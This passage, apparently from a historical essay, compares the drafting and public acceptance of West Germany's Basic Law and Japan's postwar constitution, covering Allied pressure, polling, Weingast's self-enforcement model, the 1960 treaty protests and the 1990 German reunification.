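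The Parliamentary Council opened in Bonn on 1 September and took this draft as its main working text. The Christian Democrats (the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU) and the SPD each had 27 of the 65 votes. The liberal FDP had five, and three small parties, including the Communists, had two each. Berlin sent delegates who could speak in committee but not vote. The Council elected Konrad Adenauer of the CDU as its president. Either large party could have outvoted the other by winning over small parties. But Birke quotes the British Foreign Office's view that no Basic Law would last if either large party opposed its main provisions. Both parties reached the same conclusion and looked for compromises.

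The delegates had lived through the collapse of the Weimar Republic and wrote several clauses to prevent another. Under the Weimar constitution, parliament could dismiss a chancellor without agreeing on a successor. From July 1932 the Nazis and the Communists together held a majority in parliament, so they could bring down any government, though they would never have formed one together. Article 67 of the Basic Law therefore allows the lower house, the Bundestag, to remove a chancellor only by electing another, which is known as the constructive vote of no confidence. This rule alone would not have saved Weimar, since most Weimar governments fell when a coalition broke up or the president withdrew his support.

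The Weimar constitution also set no limit on what a two-thirds majority could change. In March 1933 the Nazis obtained such a majority through arrests and intimidation, and used it to let Hitler's cabinet make laws that contradicted the constitution. Under Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, no majority may abolish the principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, or the division of the country into states that take part in legislation. The clause cannot stop a coup, but it prevents the people behind one from claiming that they acted legally.

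Under Article 21, the Federal Constitutional Court can declare a party unconstitutional if the party seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. Because judges decide on a ban, a government cannot outlaw its rivals on its own. Preuss connects the article with the "militant democracy" that the political scientist Karl Loewenstein had recommended in the 1930s. Carlo Schmid, a leading Social Democrat on the Council, put the same idea to his colleagues in September 1948, calling for intolerance towards those who would use democracy to kill it.

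The Council also put basic rights at the front of the text and bound every public authority to them. It provided for almost no referendums. Preuss thinks Germans overestimated the part referendums had played in Weimar's fall.

The Letter of Advice helps distinguish German ideas from Allied ones. It contains no request for an unamendable core, a constructive vote of no confidence or a power to ban parties, and the Herrenchiemsee experts had proposed versions of all three before the Allies intervened in the drafting. The constitutional court had both Allied and German origins. The Allies and the experts both wanted judges to review federal laws, and the experts knew the special constitutional court that Austria had set up in 1920. Allied and German wishes also overlapped on emergency powers, because Weimar's presidents had ruled by decree. The unamendable core went further than the Allies had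 asked on federalism, one of their three main conditions, by preventing any later German majority from removing the federal structure.

People outside the Council could also influence the text. Elisabeth Selbert, a Social Democratic lawyer and one of four women among the delegates, proposed the sentence "Men and women have equal rights". The Council's main committee rejected it in December 1948 but accepted it in January, after women's groups across the western zones protested. In Japan, Beate Sirota, a member of MacArthur's staff, drafted the equivalent articles.

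### The dispute over federal powers and finance

The Allies wrote none of these clauses, but they watched the Council closely. Each governor kept a liaison office near Bonn, and its officers collected information and dropped hints at dinners and cocktail parties. When the Council passed a resolution in September condemning the conviction of demonstrators in the Soviet sector of Berlin, the governors warned it to keep to its task. On 19 October the liaison officers told Adenauer's deputy that the draft finance rules gave the central government too much power. Adenauer complained that such messages should come to him in writing, because delegates misunderstood what they heard at parties.

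On 22 November he received a formal aide-mémoire that turned the main points of the secret Letter of Advice into explicit requirements and added rules for the civil service. The Council replied that it regarded the paper as a detailed explanation of Document I and would continue under the mandate the German people had given it. According to a telegram of 2 December in the files of the Office of the Historian, some delegates feared that the intervention would discredit federalism by making it look like a foreign demand.

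The argument was mainly about money. The Allies reasoned that states which depended on the central government for funds could make little use of their other powers, so each state needed taxes of its own to control and collect. The SPD wanted strong central finances to rebuild a ruined economy and carry out its programme. The Council's financial experts thought that separate tax systems would be costly and inefficient. As a different safeguard, they proposed giving the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, an absolute veto over federal financial laws that affected the states.

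By February 1949 the Council had a draft that both large parties could accept. The governors discussed it on 16 February, and *The United States Political Adviser for Germany (Murphy) to the Assistant Secretary* gives the fullest account of the discussion. Clay was "greatly disappointed". The draft left the states almost no financial powers, and he thought that "we can probably only get what we want by dictating it". He was willing to reject the draft even if that meant there would be no West German government. Koenig shared his criticisms. Robertson agreed that the draft departed from the Allied requirements but doubted that its faults were serious enough to justify rejection. He said it was a hard-won compromise between the SPD and the CDU, and that if the Allies reopened it, the SPD might turn against the whole constitution.

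In a joint memorandum on 2 March, the governors sought changes to the federal government's powers over legislation, finance and the police, and to the clauses on state boundaries, Berlin and the civil service. In the House of Commons on 21 March, a member asked who would be able to legislate on the ownership of industry (Hansard, 1949). The minister replied that both the states and the federal government could, but the federal government only where a single state clearly could not or where one state's law would harm others. Such a rule would have made it difficult to carry out a national programme of public ownership, which the SPD favoured. Saunders sees this as part of a wider change in Allied policy, in which the Allies replaced their original aim of removing the economic base of German aggression with federal government, supervised drafting and economic development.

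The Council offered revisions in March, but the governors found them insufficient. The deadlock ended because the Allied foreign ministers, meeting in Washington, agreed on 8 April to make concessions, though they kept the decision secret. On 20 April the SPD's leader, Kurt Schumacher, staged a party conference in Hanover that rejected the Allied demands, and two days later the governors presented the milder terms.

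The SPD campaigned in the summer election on the claim that it had defended German self-determination. Adenauer, who had been ready to compromise with the Allies, said the affair had been staged. Birke finds that Adenauer was right on the facts, since Robertson had told two leading Social Democrats about the concession a week earlier. The party's defiance at Hanover therefore cannot have caused the concession. Likelier causes are the Council's refusal in March to meet the Allied terms in full and the Allies' need for a working West German state during the Berlin blockade.

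The Germans drafted a compromise within 48 hours of receiving the new terms, and the governors accepted it in Frankfurt on 25 April, according to *Agreement on Form of West German State*, a press report in Papers Past. The Council gave up the single federal tax administration that the SPD wanted. Federal offices would collect customs duties, excise and turnover tax, and state offices would collect most other taxes. In return, the Allies accepted broad federal power to legislate on taxes and allowed the federal parliament, with the Bundesrat's consent, to move revenue from richer states to poorer ones.

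### Approval and ratification

On 8 May 1949, four years to the day after the German surrender, the Council adopted the Basic Law by 53 votes to 12. Six of the eight CSU delegates voted against it, as did the Communists and two other small parties.

The military governors approved the Basic Law on 12 May. In their letter to the Council's president, they praised the text for combining German democratic tradition with representative government and the rule of law, but they also set limits on it (*Letter from the Military Governors to Dr. Konrad Adenauer*, German History in Documents and Images). The federal government could not use its emergency police powers until the occupiers allowed it to. Berlin could send a few non-voting representatives to the new parliament, but the federal government could not govern the city. Except in the south-west, state boundaries could not change before a peace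 treaty unless the Allies agreed. The governors also specified the English wording they would use to interpret the federal government's power to legislate for economic unity.

By then the Allies had dropped the referendum. At the February meeting, Robertson had supported ratification by the state parliaments, while Clay, who called himself a believer in states' rights, would have let each state choose its own method. Koenig wanted to consult Paris. Article 144 of the final text required approval by the parliaments of two-thirds of the states, and ten of the eleven voted in favour between 18 and 21 May.

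Bavaria's parliament rejected the Basic Law by 101 votes to 63, with nine abstentions. Preuss writes that it wanted only a stronger federal structure, and it did not object to democracy or basic rights. Even after the Allies had forced the Council to weaken the central government, most Bavarian deputies found it too strong. In a second resolution, as Normative Orders also notes, they recognised that the Basic Law would still be valid in Bavaria. The Council proclaimed the Basic Law on 23 May.

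The new state was not sovereign. For its first years, the Basic Law was subordinate to an Occupation Statute written by the Allies, which took effect in September 1949, when the first federal government was in office. German authorities could legislate even in fields the Allies had reserved, but only if they notified the Allies first and the Allies did not object (Occupation Statute, translation held by the European history archive CVCE, 2003). The Allies also had to expressly approve every amendment to the Basic Law. A civilian High Commission replaced the military governments, and the Allies could take back full authority if they thought it necessary (German History in Documents and Images, *Decisions of the Conference of the Foreign Ministers*).

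The Council wrote the Basic Law as a provisional constitution for a divided country. The preamble referred to a transitional period and stated that the Council's action was also on behalf of the Germans who had been unable to take part. The original Article 23 listed the states where the Basic Law applied "for the time being", including Greater Berlin, and added: "In other parts of Germany it shall be put into force on their accession." Under Article 146, the last, the Basic Law would lapse on the day when "a constitution adopted by a free decision of the German people" came into force. In 1990 Germans had to choose between extending the existing order to new territories under Article 23 and replacing it under Article 146.

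### How far the Allies imposed the Basic Law

West Germany's constitution was much less imposed than Japan's. The Allies in Germany set conditions, and German delegates spent eight months drafting a text within them, whereas SCAP handed the Japanese cabinet a finished text. Clay's ultimate threat was to withhold a West German state, which would have left the Germans under the military government they already had. This was milder than the threat Japan faced, that the emperor would be tried. The Germans could also exploit differences between three occupiers, while the Japanese cabinet dealt with one. The German public knew about the Allied pressure, since the SPD campaigned on it in the summer of 1949, but SCAP's censors hid its role in writing the constitution from the Japanese public.

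The Allied demands also fell within the range of what Germans wanted. The SPD preferred a stronger central government than the Basic Law created and the CSU a weaker one, so Allied pressure in the dispute over finance favoured one group of elected Germans over another. This supports the view that the Basic Law is a German constitution written under Allied limits. Preuss instead calls the process mutual learning, because both sides had studied how constitutions fail, but this description is too generous to Clay, who was considering dictation in February.

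The other reading starts from the fact that the population never voted on the Basic Law. Voters had elected the state parliaments in 1946 and 1947, before anyone had proposed a West German state to them, and those parliaments both chose the drafters and approved the draft. Germans in the Soviet zone had no say. Yet the preamble, like Japan's, attributes the constitution to the people, in this case acting "by virtue of its constituent power". The Allies decided that there would be a western state, held a veto over its constitution and suspended the parts they disliked.

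The Allies had asked for a referendum on the Basic Law, but democratic German politicians talked them out of it. This makes the comparison with Japan awkward for anyone who blames the occupiers alone. Preuss argues that a referendum held on Allied orders might have weakened the Basic Law by making it look more foreign. This is plausible but impossible to test, and it would excuse almost any government that preferred not to consult its voters. Article 146 is the stronger defence, because in it the drafters admitted that the German people had not yet freely decided on a constitution, an admission missing from Japan's constitution.

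## How the two constitutions came to be accepted, 1947 to 1989

In March 1949, while the Parliamentary Council was still disputing taxation with the Allies, the Allensbach polling institute asked West Germans how interested they were in their future constitution. Four in ten were indifferent, and only about a fifth were very interested. According to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS-Umfrage Trends in der deutschen öffentlichen Meinung 1945-49*, a summary of the U.S. military government's surveys, fewer Germans felt informed about politics in 1949 than in 1947, and four in ten had little interest in politics.

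Japan's constitution began with more public support than West Germany's, since many Japanese, probably most, welcomed its main principles in 1946. But conservatives who wanted to rewrite it took power soon after the occupation ended. In both countries acceptance took between ten and thirty years, depending on what counts as acceptance.

### West German opinion

Dalton's *Changing Political Cultures* reports that when the Americans began polling in 1945, they found that about one German in six was still a convinced Nazi, and that more than two-thirds of people in the American zone preferred to leave politics to others. The polls also showed that for several years half the public thought National Socialism had been a good idea badly carried out.

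These attitudes changed slowly. In an Allensbach poll in June 1951, 40 per cent judged the men who had tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944 favourably, according to Landschaftsverband Rheinland's *Coming to Terms with the Past*. In May 1955, when West Germany became largely sovereign, 48 per cent agreed that Hitler would have been one of the greatest German statesmen but for the war.

Many of the same people nevertheless voted for democratic parties. Spicka reports in *Creating a CDU/CSU Public Relations Machine* that the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and liberals together won 72.1 per cent of the vote in 1949 and 83.5 per cent in 1953. Arzheimer's *Party Identification Germany* puts their combined share at 99 per cent throughout the 1970s, with turnout above 90 per cent. Their share was this high partly because the Constitutional Court banned the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in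 1952 and the Communists in 1956, and because small parties had trouble reaching the five per cent of votes needed to enter parliament. But these rules don't explain the high turnout, and the remaining monarchists and Nazis mostly stayed passive.

Opinions followed some years later. In the table, the figures on Bismarck and on democracy come from Dalton, and those on Germany's best period come from Allensbach.

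| What West Germans answered | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Bismarck had "done the most for Germany" | 35% (1951) | 18% (1964) |
| The present was Germany's best time in the century | 2% (1951) | about 62% (1963) |
| Democracy was the best form of government | a bare majority (early 1950s) | almost everyone (mid-1960s) |
| Political institutions were a source of national pride | 7% (1959) | 31% (1978) |

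In 1959 the American political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba surveyed people in five countries, using an open question to ask what they were most proud of about their country. Eighty-five per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons mentioned their political institutions, but only 7 per cent of West Germans did. More West Germans named the economy or the qualities of the German people. Ten years after the Basic Law was adopted, most West Germans obeyed it and voted under it without any attachment to it. Another American political scientist, David Conradt, found in *Changing German Political Culture* (1980) that the share of West Germans who mentioned their political institutions had risen to 31 per cent by 1978.

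West Germans therefore came to accept the Basic Law in stages. Most voters supported parties loyal to it by 1953, nearly everyone preferred democracy by the mid-1960s, and a sizeable minority took pride in their institutions by the late 1970s. Heinig and Schorkopf (2019), in *70 Jahre Grundgesetz*, trace the term "constitutional patriotism" to an article that the political scientist Dolf Sternberger published in 1979 for the Basic Law's thirtieth anniversary. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas took up the term to describe a loyalty to the constitution's principles that did not depend on pride in German history.

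The polls of the 1950s may overstate West Germans' early support for democracy. Ostrow, writing on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, points out that West German polling was partly meant to show worried foreigners that the country had changed. If respondents knew which answers looked good, some of those who gave democratic answers were not sincere. Support for democracy would then have started lower, and grown more since, than the figures suggest.

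### Japanese opinion

After SCAP's censorship ended, the Japanese could read about how their constitution had come about, and conservative attacks on it intensified, as Elkins and colleagues recount. Yoshio Oishi, a law professor at Kyoto University, was an early critic. According to Sasaki, Oishi held that people obey a law in spirit only if it fits the national sentiment of their time and country. He thought the Americans had ignored Japan's history and traditions, so the constitution could not earn that kind of obedience.

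Polls by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* went against him. In the early 1950s the public was split fairly evenly over amending the constitution to allow a regular army. Opponents of the change were clearly ahead by the late 1950s, and in the 1960s and 1970s they usually outnumbered supporters by at least two to one. The polls also bear on the doubt about 1946, when people had judged the text without knowing who wrote it, because they suggest that people did not turn against it when they found out. They cannot show that people would have chosen it in 1946, since those polled had already lived under it for years.

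The Japanese public came to accept Article 9 as the government applied it. The government had founded the Self-Defense Forces in 1954, and Beer reports that the great majority of the public considered them constitutional as long as they stayed small, helped after natural disasters and did not fight abroad. Over 80 per cent supported Article 9 as late as 1996, so many people must have supported both the article and the Self-Defense Forces, and the polls do not show that the Japanese wanted no armed forces at all.

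### The end of the occupations

Japan became sovereign on 28 April 1952, when the San Francisco peace treaty took effect. American troops stayed under a security treaty that took effect the same day. Until 1960, they could help put down large-scale riots that an outside power had stirred up, if the Japanese government asked.

The peace treaty left Okinawa and the neighbouring islands under American administration. Close to a million people there lived outside the constitution in practice for another twenty years, until the islands returned to Japan on 15 May 1972. An American high commissioner, always an army general, could annul the laws of their elected legislature, and they had no members in the Diet until 1970. The American bases on Okinawa provided much of the protection that allowed Japan to keep its own forces small. Mainland Japan could accept Article 9 comfortably partly because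 these bases were located among Okinawans, whom the constitution did not then protect.

West Germany became independent in stages. Merritt (1980), in *Political Perspectives in Germany*, calls it only "nominally sovereign" at first. The Allies relaxed the Occupation Statute in 1951 and ended it on 5 May 1955, just before West Germany joined NATO. They kept their troops in the country, their authority in Berlin and their rights over "Germany as a whole", including those concerning reunification. They also reserved emergency powers to protect their troops. These powers lapsed in 1968, when the Bundestag wrote its own emergency powers into the Basic Law.

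Foreign troops stayed in both countries, but laws and constitutional amendments no longer needed foreign officials' approval. Outside enforcement had become much less certain, though a general or prime minister planning a coup in the 1950s would still have had to consider how Washington would respond.

### Weingast's game

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the American political scientist Barry Weingast explains how a constitution can survive without an enforcer. He imagines a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. A simple set of payoffs illustrates the logic.

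If the ruler respects the constitution's limits, each group receives 8. If he breaks them, he takes 3 from each group, and the groups then decide at the same time whether to resist. A group that resists loses 1. If both resist, the ruler falls and neither group loses the 3, but if only one resists, the resistance fails. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B resists | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
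| **A resists** | 7, 7 | 4, 5 |
| **A gives in** | 5, 4 | 5, 5 |

If A expects B to give in, A gives in too, because it would get 5 by giving in and only 4 by resisting alone. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 5, although they could have had 7 by resisting together. If A instead expects B to resist, A also resists, because it would get 7 rather than 5. Both outcomes are stable because neither group can do better by changing its choice alone.

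Whether each group resists depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B resisting. Resisting is then worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 3*p* to A, while giving in is worth 5 whatever B does. A therefore resists if *p* is greater than one third.

A written constitution can push *p* above that level. Without one, A may see an abuse where B sees ordinary government, and each knows they may disagree. But if a well-known text requires an election every four years and the ruler cancels one, each group can see the breach and knows that the other sees it too. A ruler who expects them to resist together will not attempt a breach, so open resistance is rare under a stable constitution.

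A clever ruler would attack one group at a time. Suppose he takes 3 from B, gives 1 of it to A and keeps the rest. A gets 9 by standing aside and 7 by helping B, so if there were only one round, it would stand aside. Weingast answers that the game repeats. If A abandons B, B will not help when the ruler turns on A, and A will get 5 in every later round instead of 8. Standing aside therefore gains A 2 now but loses it 3 in every later round. With these payoffs, A does better by helping B as long as it values each round at least two-fifths as much as the round before.

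If a foreign army reverses a violation with probability *r*, a group that gives in can expect 8 if the army acts and 5 if it does not, an average of 5 + 3*r*. When *r* is above two-thirds, this is more than the 7 the group would get by resisting, so it does best to leave resistance to the army, even if it is sure that the other group would resist. The constitution is safe while the army stays. When the army leaves, *r* falls to zero and the groups must rely on each other, though neither has ever seen the other resist. If each puts the chance of the other's resisting below one-third, the next violation will succeed. Elkins and colleagues add that a leader who expects such apathy is more likely to attempt a violation. They see the same danger in a constitution that rests on a bargain among a few politicians, because the enforcer's departure changes what each of them can get away with.

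The model is weak as an explanation of history because it shows that two outcomes are possible but does not predict which one a country will reach. In hindsight, one can call any constitution that lasted self-enforcing. To support that claim, one has to find people who gave something up to defend the constitution, or powerful people who wanted to break it and decided that they could not.

### The bargain in Japan

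Elkins and colleagues think Japan meets this test. When the Diet debated the constitution in 1946, members argued most about the emperor and Article 9. The left wanted Article 9 as a guarantee against a return to militarism, while the right cared most about the throne. The constitution gave each side something it valued and something it disliked. American pressure could bring about this bargain, but its survival after 1952 depended entirely on domestic pressure.

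The two-thirds rule for amendments let each side protect the part of the constitution it valued. In the election of February 1955 the two Socialist parties won 156 of the 467 seats in the lower house, the smallest number that could block an amendment. They reunited in October. The conservatives merged in November to form the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which wanted to revise the constitution. The LDP governed Japan almost without a break for the rest of the Cold War but never had the two-thirds majority it needed. The Socialists were too weak to abolish the throne or change the economic system, and a complete rewriting would have endangered Article 9, so they were better off with the constitution as it stood.

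The LDP was divided over the constitution. Members who wanted to revise it followed Ichiro Hatoyama and later Nobusuke Kishi. The pragmatists were willing to leave it alone. They followed Yoshida, who had met with Whitney in February 1946, and later Hayato Ikeda and Eisaku Sato.

This account works better for the left than for the right. The left defended Article 9 because the LDP wanted to change it. Hardly anyone with power threatened the throne after 1952, and a revised constitution could have kept the emperor and even raised his status. The revisionists tolerated the constitution mainly because they lacked the votes to change it. This does not explain why they obeyed the amendment rule when they controlled the government, the police and the armed forces. Kishi came closest to testing what would happen if a prime minister stopped following the rules.

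### The protests of 1960

Kishi became prime minister in 1957. He had served in the wartime cabinet, and the Americans had held him for three years as a suspected war criminal. Sasaki describes Kishi's aim as an "autonomous constitution" that would recognise Japan's right to defend itself and turn the Self-Defense Forces into a national military. Because he lacked the votes for that, Kishi started with the security treaty. The version he signed in January 1960 removed the clause on riots and committed the United States to defend Japan, but it gave Japan a larger part in its own defence. The Socialists considered this a breach of Article 9.

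On 19 May they staged a sit-in to stop the speaker of the lower house from opening a vote. Police carried them out, and around midnight the LDP approved the treaty without them. Demonstrations against the treaty had gone on for months, but after that night they grew far larger, and many people now marched to defend parliamentary government. Hundreds of thousands surrounded the Diet. A student died in a clash with police on 15 June, and the government had to call off a visit by President Eisenhower. Kishi wanted to send the Self-Defense Forces against the crowds, but the head of the Defense Agency refused. On 23 June, the day the treaty took effect, Kishi announced that he would resign. Ikeda, a pragmatist, replaced him.

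Elkins and colleagues treat this as the moment when citizens overcame the problem in Weingast's game. Kishi had openly broken the rules, so each person could expect others to object, and enough of them did to bring him down. One can doubt how much the constitution had to do with it, since many demonstrators hated the American alliance or Kishi himself and would have marched whatever the procedure. They also failed to stop the treaty, which is still in force. But the size of the crowds after 19 May suggests that how the vote was held mattered a good deal. LDP members who did not object to the alliance also turned against Kishi, as group A has to do in the game when the ruler attacks only group B.

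Voters blamed Kishi rather than his party. The LDP won 296 seats in November 1960, a comfortable majority but 16 short of two-thirds. Ikeda had promised to double incomes within ten years and did not try to revise the constitution. The Japanese settled this constitutional conflict themselves, eight years after the occupation ended. The Americans, who had written the constitution, did not intervene at any point, although the old treaty and its clause on riots were in force throughout the crisis.

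### The Commission on the Constitution

The revisionists had also tried a more orderly approach through the Commission on the Constitution, which the Diet created in 1956 to study the text's origins and propose changes. The Socialists refused to join because they expected it to recommend revision. *The Constitution, Critical Rhetoric, And Public Argument* (2002) describes a rival study group founded in 1958 by liberal intellectuals, including the physicist and Nobel laureate Hideki Yukawa. They lectured around the country and published books and articles defending the constitution. One member, the philosopher Osamu Kuno, urged people to read the text for themselves in the light of their own lives, since otherwise the official interpretation would become the only one. Weingast's model requires something close to this, because citizens can hold a government to its limits only if they have their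 own idea of where those limits are. The new constitution's everyday Japanese helped, since few people could follow the archaic legal style of the Meiji Constitution.

The Commission reported in 1964, and the government took no action. Most of the Commission's members favoured some revision, but they could not agree on what to change, even though none of them were Socialists. Their disagreement suggests that the Socialists' blocking minority was not the only reason the constitution survived unrevised.

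### Other explanations

Law gives the public more weight than the parties, arguing that a democratic constitution lasts if it has widespread popular support, whatever the governing elite thinks of it. In his view, the amendment rule only helped the Japanese public get its way. His account fits the years before 1989 as well as that of Elkins and colleagues does, because the Socialists and the public wanted the same thing. The two accounts predict different outcomes after the Socialists collapsed in the 1990s. Elkins and colleagues concluded in 2008 that the old bargain no longer held and that Japan would probably amend its constitution within a few years. Ten years later, Sasaki was still writing about plans for a first amendment. This favours Law's account, though the referendum requirement gave the public its own veto.

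Economic growth is the most obvious alternative explanation to both accounts. West Germans grew richer every year in the 1950s, and their answers to Almond and Verba suggest that they valued the economy well before they valued the constitution. The Weimar Republic was less fortunate, and Depenheuer (2019), in *Das Glück des Grundgesetzes*, argues that its constitution was much better than its reputation and failed because of the times. Recessions help to separate loyalty to the constitution from satisfaction with growth. In West Germany's first recession, in 1966 and 1967, the far-right National Democratic Party entered several state parliaments, but it missed the five per cent threshold in the federal election of 1969. The recession after the oil shock of 1973 was deeper, yet the established parties still took 99 per cent of the vote. Pride in political institutions was far higher in 1978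 than in 1959. Growth was probably essential in the early 1950s, when the constitution had little else in its favour, and mattered much less by the mid-1970s.

Acceptance may have grown because older people died and were replaced by people who had grown up with the constitution. Dalton partly credits new generations. In Japan, more than half the electorate of 1987 had finished primary school since the constitution took effect. In West Germany, however, opinion changed too quickly for this to be the whole explanation. Roughly a quarter of the adult population turned over between 1951 and 1964. If 52 per cent preferred democracy at the start, the share would have reached only 77 per cent even if every newcomer was a democrat and nobody who died was. Dalton reports near unanimity, so many older Germans must have changed their minds. The rise in pride from 7 to 31 per cent was much smaller and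 took nineteen years, so new generations could account for all of it.

The Cold War gave the right in both countries a reason to accept the constitutions, since the alternative to the American camp was the Soviet one. American protection also spared both countries much of the cost of defence. But protection and a nearby enemy did not guarantee a stable constitution. South Korea was also under American protection and had an even closer enemy, yet its army seized power in 1961. In Japan the alliance caused the worst constitutional crisis of the period. In Germany, support for the Basic Law may well have depended on the Soviet threat in 1950, but it no longer did by the time that threat ended. LSE's *Critically democratic explaining the collapse and revival of political support in Germany* (2019) includes pride in the Basic Law among the forms of support that held firm during unification and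 increased afterwards.

West Germany also had the Federal Constitutional Court. *Wie wirkt die Verfassung?*, an article for the Basic Law's 75th anniversary, credits the constitution, as the Court has shaped it, with contributing to freedom and prosperity. In 1960 several states governed by Social Democrats sued to stop Adenauer from setting up a federally controlled national television channel. The Court ruled for them in February 1961, and Adenauer, though furious, gave up the channel. The ruling showed the Social Democrats, who had lost every federal election so far, that they could still win disputes under the constitution.

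A court can also serve some of the function of the well-known text in Weingast's model, because people learn from its rulings that a government has exceeded its limits. This may be why the Basic Law works even though the public knows so little about it. In 2019 half of Germans had no idea how long it had been in force, according to Institut für Demoskopie Allensbach's *70 Jahre Grundgesetz* (2019), yet in 2024 81 per cent told MIDEM (2024) that it had proved itself. Japan shows that such a court is helpful but not necessary. Its Supreme Court has struck down very few laws, and Beer, who criticises it for this, still lists it and the constitution as the country's most trusted institutions.

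Japan relied more on reinterpretation. Law finds that it changed the rules by which the state actually operates but left the written constitution alone. The government read Article 9 as allowing forces for self-defence, although most of the country's constitutional lawyers still doubted this in the 1990s. West Germany faced the same problem in the 1950s and amended its constitution to permit an army. Moeller counts more than sixty amendments to the Basic Law in all. Neither constitution would have lasted so comfortably if the country had been unable to adapt it. Japan could do so only through reinterpretation, because the LDP lacked the votes for amendment. Reinterpretation also gave the revisionists much of what they wanted, so they had less reason to risk protests like those of 1960.

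The Japanese solution let the government change what a clause meant, which made it harder for citizens to tell when the government had broken it. In practice the Japanese watched for breaches of limits that are not in the text of Article 9, such as the rule that the forces must not fight abroad and the ceiling on defence spending of one per cent of national output, which the cabinet adopted in 1976. The 1987 budget of Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone, a lifelong revisionist, exceeded that ceiling only slightly, at 1.004 per cent.

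## German reunification and Japan's amendment debate, 1990 to 2026

By the late 1980s most West Germans and most Japanese supported their constitutions, but neither people had ever voted on the text. Their support counts for more if they could have chosen a different constitution. Germans had that opportunity in 1990. The Japanese have formally had it since 1952, and in 2026 their government was trying to use it.

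### Two routes to German unity

The Parliamentary Council had left two routes to reunite Germany: accession under Article 23, which the Saarland had used in 1957, and a new constitution under Article 146. After the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989, the two routes became rival political programmes.

Chancellor Helmut Kohl and his Christian Democrats wanted accession, mainly because it was quick. More than 2,000 people a day were leaving East Germany for the West at the start of 1990, and nobody knew how long Mikhail Gorbachev would be able to agree to unity. Accession also left the Federal Republic's treaties and its membership of NATO and the European Community in place. Writing a new constitution would have taken much longer and could have reopened every compromise of 1949.

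Many Social Democrats and most of the East German civic movement preferred Article 146. Habermas, the philosopher of constitutional patriotism, argued in the weekly *Die Zeit* in March 1990 that citizens of both German states should vote on their common constitution. He feared that unity would otherwise rest on pride in the Deutschmark.

East Germans had already begun writing a constitution of their own. The Central Round Table in East Berlin, where opposition groups met the Communists and their allied parties, set up a drafting group at its first session on 7 December 1989. The draft, finished in April 1990, included rights to work and housing, protected citizens' movements as well as parties, and provided for referendums. Preuss, whose account of the Basic Law's origins appears earlier, was one of several West German lawyers who advised the group, so this draft also had outside help. The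 Round Table wanted to put it to a referendum on 17 June, the anniversary of the 1953 uprising.

By then East Germans had voted in their first free parliamentary election, held on 18 March with a turnout of 93 per cent. The Alliance for Germany, led by the eastern Christian Democrats, campaigned for rapid accession and won 48 per cent, against 22 per cent for the Social Democrats. Bündnis 90, a list of civic groups that had led the protests of 1989, won 2.9 per cent. Its posters had attacked Article 23 with a recorded telephone message, "no connection under this number", a pun on *Anschluss*, which means both connection and annexation. On 26 April the new parliament, the Volkskammer, voted 179 to 167 against sending the Round Table's draft to committee.

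In the early hours of 23 August the Volkskammer voted 294 to 62, with seven abstentions, to join the Federal Republic on 3 October. Gregor Gysi, who led the renamed Communist party, told the deputies that they had just decided the end of their state, and many applauded.

The two German governments settled the terms in the Unification Treaty of 31 August 1990. It deleted Article 23 and changed the preamble to record that the Germans had achieved their unity. It kept Article 146 in a new form, so the Basic Law will still lapse if the German people freely adopt another constitution. The treaty also recommended that parliament consider within two years whether to apply Article 146 and hold a referendum.

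The four wartime Allies gave up their remaining rights in a separate treaty, signed in Moscow on 12 September. They set one last condition on the Basic Law, that it contain nothing that could support a claim to territory beyond the borders of the two German states and Berlin, and did not ask to approve the rest.

### What East Germans agreed to

There is a good case that this was consent. In Japan's election of April 1946, voters could not easily separate the constitution from other issues. How to unify was one of the main issues in East Germany's election of March 1990, and voters could choose between parties on each side of it. Accession then won the votes of 294 deputies, almost three-quarters of the whole chamber. More than 300,000 Soviet soldiers were still in East Germany, but they did not interfere, and no Western army could have forced the vote.

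A referendum would not necessarily have been better evidence. In April 1968 East Germany's Communist government held one on its own constitution and announced that 94.5 per cent had voted yes, but most East Germans abandoned that constitution when they were first free to do so.

A counterargument is that voters in 1990 had to take the Basic Law along with the Deutschmark. Those who wanted western money and living standards as soon as possible had little reason to hold out for different constitutional rights. The Alliance for Germany also fell just short of half the vote. Social Democratic deputies later helped pass accession, although their party had preferred the other route during the campaign.

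East Germans had little influence on the terms either. Wolfgang Schäuble, who negotiated the treaty for Bonn, reminded the eastern delegation that East Germany was joining the Federal Republic and not the reverse. About one in five citizens of the united country came from the east, so they could not change the Basic Law afterwards without substantial western support. For people who had lived under a Soviet-backed order for forty years, this was a second settlement written by others.

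Abortion law shows how coming under the Basic Law could affect East Germans. Since 1972, East German women had been able to end a pregnancy in the first twelve weeks, and the Unification Treaty let East and West keep different rules for a time. In 1992 the Bundestag adopted a similar twelve-week rule for all of Germany, with compulsory counselling. The Federal Constitutional Court struck it down in May 1993, holding that the Basic Law protects unborn life and that most such abortions must remain unlawful, though the state need not punish them. The court had no judge from East Germany until Ines Härtel joined it in 2020.

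East Germans chose to join the Federal Republic more clearly than West Germans had ever chosen the Basic Law. But their consent to the constitution itself was weaker, because they could either accept it or delay unity, with almost no chance to amend it first.

### The commission and the missing referendum

In January 1992, parliament acted on the treaty's recommendation and set up a Joint Constitutional Commission of 64 members, half from the Bundestag and half from the Bundesrat. The five eastern states sent ten of the Bundesrat's members, and a few of the Bundestag's members were also easterners. The Social Democrats wanted more direct democracy and a referendum on the revised text. The Christian Democrats thought the Basic Law had already proved itself and needed neither. Every recommendation required a two-thirds majority, so the Christian Democrats could block both.

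The Bundestag and Bundesrat made modest changes to the Basic Law in 1994. The amendments obliged the state to promote equality between women and men and to protect the environment, and they prohibited discrimination against disabled people. They did not include the rights to work and housing that the Round Table had proposed.

Eastern voters had more say over their state constitutions. In 1992, Brandenburg's voters approved by a large majority a constitution that took up several of the Round Table's ideas. Mecklenburg-West Pomerania and Thuringia also held referendums on theirs. A referendum on the federal constitution would therefore also have been possible, and the decision not to hold one was political.

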